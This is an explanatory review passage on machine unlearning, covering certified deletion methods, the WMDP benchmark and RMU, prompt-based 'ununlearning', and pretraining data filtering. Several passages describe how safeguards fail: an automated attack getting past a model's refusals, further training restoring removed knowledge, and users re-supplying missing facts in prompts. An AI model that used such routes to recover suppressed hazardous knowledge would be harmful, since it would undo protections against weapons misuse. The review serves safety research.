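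Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Descend or Rewind?*, prove a guarantee for stochastic D2D on strongly convex losses, provided the forget set is a small enough share of the data. Random batches make the distance between the updated and retrained weights random, so they bound its average square and use Markov's inequality to show that the distance exceeds a certain limit with probability at most δ. This makes the noise grow with 1/√δ, a factor of 1,000 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The random batches also leave an error that more descent can't remove, though smaller steps reduce it.

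The proof doesn't need a limit on the loss's slope. But it can't guarantee that Descent-to-Delete is faster than retraining, because retraining might start close to the new minimum.

Mu and Klabjan compare D2D with rewinding. In rewinding, the operator saves the weights K steps before the end of training, then answers a deletion request by restoring them and running K steps on the retained data. Rewinding always takes less computation than retraining, and its guarantee extends to nonconvex losses.

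However, the bound for non-convex losses grows exponentially with the number of training steps. Consider two training runs from the same starting point, one with the forget set and one without. Whenever a batch includes a record from the forget set, the runs can move slightly apart. On a strongly convex loss, every step also pulls them back together, so the distance stays bounded. On a convex loss, the steps don't amplify existing differences, so the distance grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. A non-convex loss has ridges, and two nearby points on opposite sides of a ridge descend in opposite directions. One step can then multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + ηM, where η is the step size. Over T training steps these factors compound, and the bound on the average distance after rewinding is

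(2Lk/(nM)) · ((1 + ηM)^T − (1 + ηM)^K).

Mu and Klabjan's hospital experiment shows how loose the bound can be. With η = 0.001, an estimated M of 0.06 and about 71,000 training steps, (1 + ηM)^T is about 70. If the operator rewinds 14% of the training, the bound is roughly 19, while the region of weights is only 20 wide. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.2, the formula requires noise of almost 180 per weight, which would make the model useless.

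Mu and Klabjan's main experiments leave out the noise, so they measure how much each method forgets in practice and don't test the guarantee. One experiment uses eICU, a database of intensive care stays, to train a network with about 136,000 weights to predict whether a patient will stay longer than a week. The forget set is about 1% of the data. The other trains a gender classifier with 11 million weights on Lacuna-100, which has 32,000 photographs of 100 people's faces, and the forget set is about 2%. They gave both methods equal computation, then measured the distance to the retrained weights, performance on the forget set, and the success of membership inference attacks.

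On eICU, rewinding moved the weights towards the retrained ones and lowered performance on the forget set but not on other data. D2D kept reducing the loss instead of making the model forget. It moved the weights away from both the original and the retrained ones, and performance improved on all the data, including the forget set.

On Lacuna-100, D2D barely changed the model's weights. Mu and Klabjan suggest that it had stalled at a stationary point, where the slope of the loss is close to zero. Unlike a strongly convex loss, a neural network's loss can have many such points, and the one where training ended may still depend on the deleted photographs. Running D2D for many steps lowered performance on test data. Rewinding moved the weights away from the original model but not noticeably closer to the retrained one, though it did lower performance on the forget set. On both datasets, more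 unlearning generally made the attacks less successful, especially with rewinding, but the results were erratic.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that requires neither convexity nor a limit on curvature. In its main method, the operator first shrinks the trained weights to a fixed maximum length, so that any two starting models are within a known distance of each other. The operator then fine-tunes on the retained data, capping the size of each gradient and adding noise at every step. The caps limit how far apart two models can drift, and the noise gradually hides the difference between them.

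This guarantee uses a weaker definition. Koloskova and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the result of applying the same noisy fine-tuning to a model trained without the forget set, rather than with a model retrained from scratch. A procedure that set every weight to zero would pass this test, so the guarantee is useful only if the model also stays accurate. They report that their method outperformed existing baselines.

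Mu and Klabjan tested Koloskova and colleagues' method against rewinding on eICU, this time with noise, at ε = 10⁷ and δ = 0.2. A guarantee that loose means almost nothing, and Mu and Klabjan's own theorem covers ε only up to 1. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing, the attacks scored between 0.49 and 0.52 against both methods and against retraining, with margins of error of about 0.03, so these scores can't show which method protects people better. The methods differed more clearly in accuracy. On a similar scale for predictions on test data, the original model and Koloskova and colleagues' method both scored 0.74, while rewinding scored 0.72.

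## Removing dangerous knowledge from language models

The methods so far remove records that the operator can identify. Since about 2023, researchers have also used the word "unlearning" for work on large language models, where the aim is often to remove knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) distinguish unlearning for privacy, which removes a known part of the training data and is judged against retraining without it, from unlearning for "content regulation", which removes whatever knowledge leads to forbidden output, wherever the model picked it up.

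If the hospital deletes one patient's record out of 10,000, the unlearned model should make almost the same predictions as before, because a retrained model would. A company worried about bioweapons instead wants its model to lose an ability, and it cares little about which documents the ability came from.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), including Seth Neel, the first author of *Descent-to-Delete*, call the two goals removal and suppression in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They argue that neither goal guarantees the other, because a model can stop producing content that its weights still encode, and can produce something very similar to a document it never saw.

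### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) made an influential early attempt at the new aim in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They developed a test of dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and a method for removing that knowledge. The test has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

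Publishing questions about the most dangerous facts would spread those facts, so the published questions cover nearby or preliminary topics. The team also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them as a private test. The model they tried, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests the public test is a reasonable proxy. A low score suggests a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score is harder to interpret because the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

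The removal method is called RMU, for "representation misdirection for unlearning". A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model further so that dangerous text produces activations that the later layers can't use. Let a(t) be the updated model's activations for token t at some chosen layer, and a₀(t) the original model's. RMU minimises

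(average of ‖a(t) − c·u‖² over dangerous text) + α · (average of ‖a(t) − a₀(t)‖² over ordinary text).

Here u is a random direction, fixed at the start, and c sets how far the activations should move in that direction. The first term pulls the activations for dangerous text towards a point unrelated to its meaning. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were, and α sets the balance between the two terms. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice, but the team found that the effect came from making the activations larger, so a random direction worked just as well.

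RMU changes weights in only three layers. For biology, the dangerous text was research papers the team had used to write the questions, and for cybersecurity it was passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues did not apply RMU to chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

The following table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Random guessing scores 25%. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, and the last two columns are subjects within it.

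| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU overall | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65 → 45 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84 → 46 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80 → 58 |

RMU seems to have removed most of the dangerous knowledge, and general knowledge survived. But it also wiped out knowledge of introductory virology in two of the three models, which is a real loss for students and doctors. The three older unlearning methods tested on Zephyr-7B did worse. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, left the model with a biology score of 43.8% and cut its MMLU score by seven points. It also reduced the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43, while RMU kept it at 7.10.

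To check whether the knowledge was merely hidden, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the model's activations. These did only slightly better than guessing. They also tried an automated attack on two prompts. It got past the original Yi-34B's refusals in under 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. But further training restored the cybersecurity scores, and Li and colleagues concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, cite a later finding that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that disrupts the model's processing whenever dangerous text appears.

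*The WMDP Benchmark* does not cite *Descent-to-Delete*, and RMU is not derived from D2D. The two projects share terminology and an earlier source, Cao and Yang's 2015 paper, which *The WMDP Benchmark* cites along with a paper that Neel co-wrote on a different method. Li and colleagues compare RMU with the original models and with other unlearning methods, but not with a model retrained without the dangerous text, which is the standard D2D uses. RMU would almost certainly fail that comparison. A model that was never trained on the forget set would not be expected to produce enormous activations on virology text, so anyone with access to the weights could tell the two models apart.

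Some later work builds directly on Neel and colleagues' definition. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026), for example, extends it to models that learn a series of tasks and still requires the unlearned model to match a retrained one.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over

The proof of D2D's guarantee fails at its first step for language models, because the sensitivity lemma requires a positive curvature m and a language model's loss has none.

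The main obstacle to certified unlearning in language models is that their loss isn't convex. Their number of weights matters less. If the loss were strongly convex, with γ = 0.6 as in the worked example, going from 100 weights to 7 billion would take only about 18 more steps per update to keep the noise from doing more damage. As the last section described, the certified methods that don't require convexity have weaker guarantees or need enough noise to ruin the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning research, still presents certified unlearning for large deployed models as a goal. Methods like SISA avoid the problem by retraining, but Bogen and colleagues point out that they work only if the developer trained the model in a special way from the start. Nobody can apply them afterwards to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3.

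Even if someone found a proof for non-convex losses, the operator would still have to supply the forget set. In the convex case, a large forget set adds few steps. Deleting k records at once moves the minimum up to about k times as far as deleting one would, as long as most of the data remain. Descent makes up for this with about log k/log(1/γ) more steps, or 14 for 1,000 documents when γ = 0.6.

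The difficulty is deciding which documents to remove. A hospital can look up a patient's row, but nobody can list every document that contains dangerous knowledge. A capable model may also work out what was removed from harmless documents. Bogen and colleagues note that a high school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Removing only the obviously dangerous papers may therefore leave the dangerous ability in place, while removing all of chemistry would make the model much less useful.

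They give an example from copyright. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contained no unlicensed studio images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some of the licensed pictures were personal photographs that include him. The model meets the retraining standard perfectly, since it was never trained on the unlicensed studio images.

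RMU needs only a sample of dangerous text. It disrupts whatever resembles that sample, so it can affect knowledge from documents that nobody identified. This is a considerable practical advantage over D2D, but RMU has no guarantee, and the damage to introductory virology shows that it separates dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge only roughly.

Even a complete forget set and exact retraining might not be enough, because users can put the missing knowledge back through the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". Suppose a developer retrains a model without any text about tigers so that it can't reason about them. The model has still learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a user explains that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have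 to remove "big" and "striped", and the model would lose its concept of a zebra.

This retrained model satisfies D2D's guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 0, but it still doesn't achieve the developer's aim. No unlearning method can do better under this guarantee, which is defined by closeness to the retrained model.

The argument is conceptual, and Shumailov and colleagues report no measurements of how often supplying the missing facts works. It also assumes that the user knows what to supply, so unlearning may still stop attackers who know nothing about the subject. It gives less protection against someone who already has instructions and, as Bogen and colleagues suggest, only needs the model to explain a difficult part. Shumailov and colleagues also treat documents a model can retrieve as part of its knowledge, so a model with access to a search engine might find the missing facts without the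 user's help.

They propose filtering the model's inputs and outputs. A filter can't be perfect either, since whether a request is dangerous may depend on its context. It must also recognise the forbidden material, so the knowledge remains in the system even if it has been removed from the model.

### Filtering the data before training

Developers can filter out dangerous text before training a model. This comes closest to the standard in *Descent-to-Delete*, because the model is never trained on the forget set. Filtering requires neither a convex loss function nor added noise. But the forget set includes only the text that an imperfect classifier catches, and users can still supply missing facts in a prompt.

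Rathi and Radford (2026) ran a detailed test in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They used classifiers to label the medical content in educational web pages, then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on those pages.

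They removed whole documents from the training data of some models and only the medical tokens from that of others. Removing only tokens preserved more biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge, since a harmless document may contain just a few medical sentences. For token removal, they either left the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them, or replaced each one with a placeholder. Only the second method really matches retraining without the data, because a token left in the input still affects how the model learns to predict the words that follow.

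With token filtering that used placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The filtered models scored around chance on multiple-choice medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. When the largest models answered common health questions in their own words, those with token filtering were about ten times less correct, as graded by another language model.

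Filtering's advantage over unlearning is clearest when someone trains the model further. Barez and colleagues review many experiments in which further training quickly restored knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove. Attempts to make unlearning more resistant have reduced efficiency, stability or performance on harmless tasks. Rathi and Radford found token filtering ten times more robust to further training than a leading unlearning method. They report a similar result from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in which filtering made a model with 6.9 billion weights ten times more robust than the best safeguards applied after training did.

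This reverses a 2024 argument by Li and colleagues, who objected to filtering because attackers could restore the knowledge with further training. Attackers can do so, but the later experiments suggest that it takes considerably less training after unlearning than after filtering. This is probably because a filtered model has to learn the subject, while an unlearned model may only have to recover access to it.

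Filtering could also make models harder to control, since a model may need to know something about a subject to recognise and refuse dangerous questions about it. Earlier studies of toxic language found such an effect, but Rathi and Radford found that in medicine, models with token filtering learned to refuse better than unfiltered ones.

Medicine is a broad subject with its own vocabulary, which probably makes it easier to filter than a narrow skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Developers of biological models already filter broadly. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the genome model Evo 2 exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and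 plants. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open also left out a large set of viral proteins. Whether the findings from language models apply to biological ones is an open question, according to the same paper.

The main drawback of filtering is that it must be done before training. If a developer discovers a danger later, the only way to filter it out is to retrain the model, which unlearning was invented to avoid.

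Distillation is a compromise in which the developer first unlearns the dangerous knowledge from the trained model, then trains a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Knowledge that remains hidden in the old weights passes to the new network only if it shows in those outputs. Rathi and Radford report that Lee and colleagues (2025) used this method to match the performance of a model trained only on harmless data. Retraining therefore still serves as the benchmark, although the match is an experimental result and not a proof. Distillation also gives up most of the saving in computation that motivated D2D, because the developer has to train a new network from scratch.

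### The dispute over unlearning as a safeguard

Advocates of unlearning, such as Li and colleagues, see it as one part of a larger system. In their main scenario, a company keeps the weights on its own servers and unlearns dangerous knowledge just before it makes the model available. If a customer trains a copy of the model through the company's service, the company can apply unlearning again afterwards. Ordinary customers would get the unlearned model, while approved virologists and security professionals could use the original. This would reduce the harm to legitimate research if the company can reliably check who its customers are.

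Bogen and colleagues also accept unlearning as one tool among many. They want researchers to test each method against a specific legal or policy aim, and regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, since no method will give perfect results. They suggest that, for many purposes, policymakers care more about a system's outputs than about what is in its weights, in which case matching a retrained model is the wrong goal.

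Barez and colleagues are more sceptical. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because an operator can identify the data to remove. They argue that a dangerous ability is different because it can arise from a combination of many harmless pieces of knowledge. Removing knowledge can also weaken other safeguards. A model without knowledge of software vulnerabilities, for example, may leave them in the code it writes.

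They also point out that damage can accumulate, because each round of unlearning starts from a model that the previous round has already made slightly worse. A long series of requests can therefore destroy useful knowledge. Neel and colleagues solved this problem for strongly convex losses, but there is no comparable result for language model methods.

The sceptics have the better case where developers publish a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further, and the developer can't add a filter or repeat the unlearning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address this risk. Where a company controls the weights, unlearning seems useful as an extra barrier behind refusals and filters, especially against people with little expertise, but it would be unwise to rely on it alone.

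Much of the evidence also comes from small, old models. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still describes the WMDP test with Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023, as the standard setting. Results on such a model may not hold for today's far more capable models, which are better at inferring missing facts from what they know or read in a prompt.

Developers appear to rely more on filtering and safety training than on unlearning. Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories do at least basic data filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information before training, then training a separate version of the model for safety and combining it with the main one through distillation. The report lists no unlearning step and leaves tailored detection of individual harms in the training data to future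 models.
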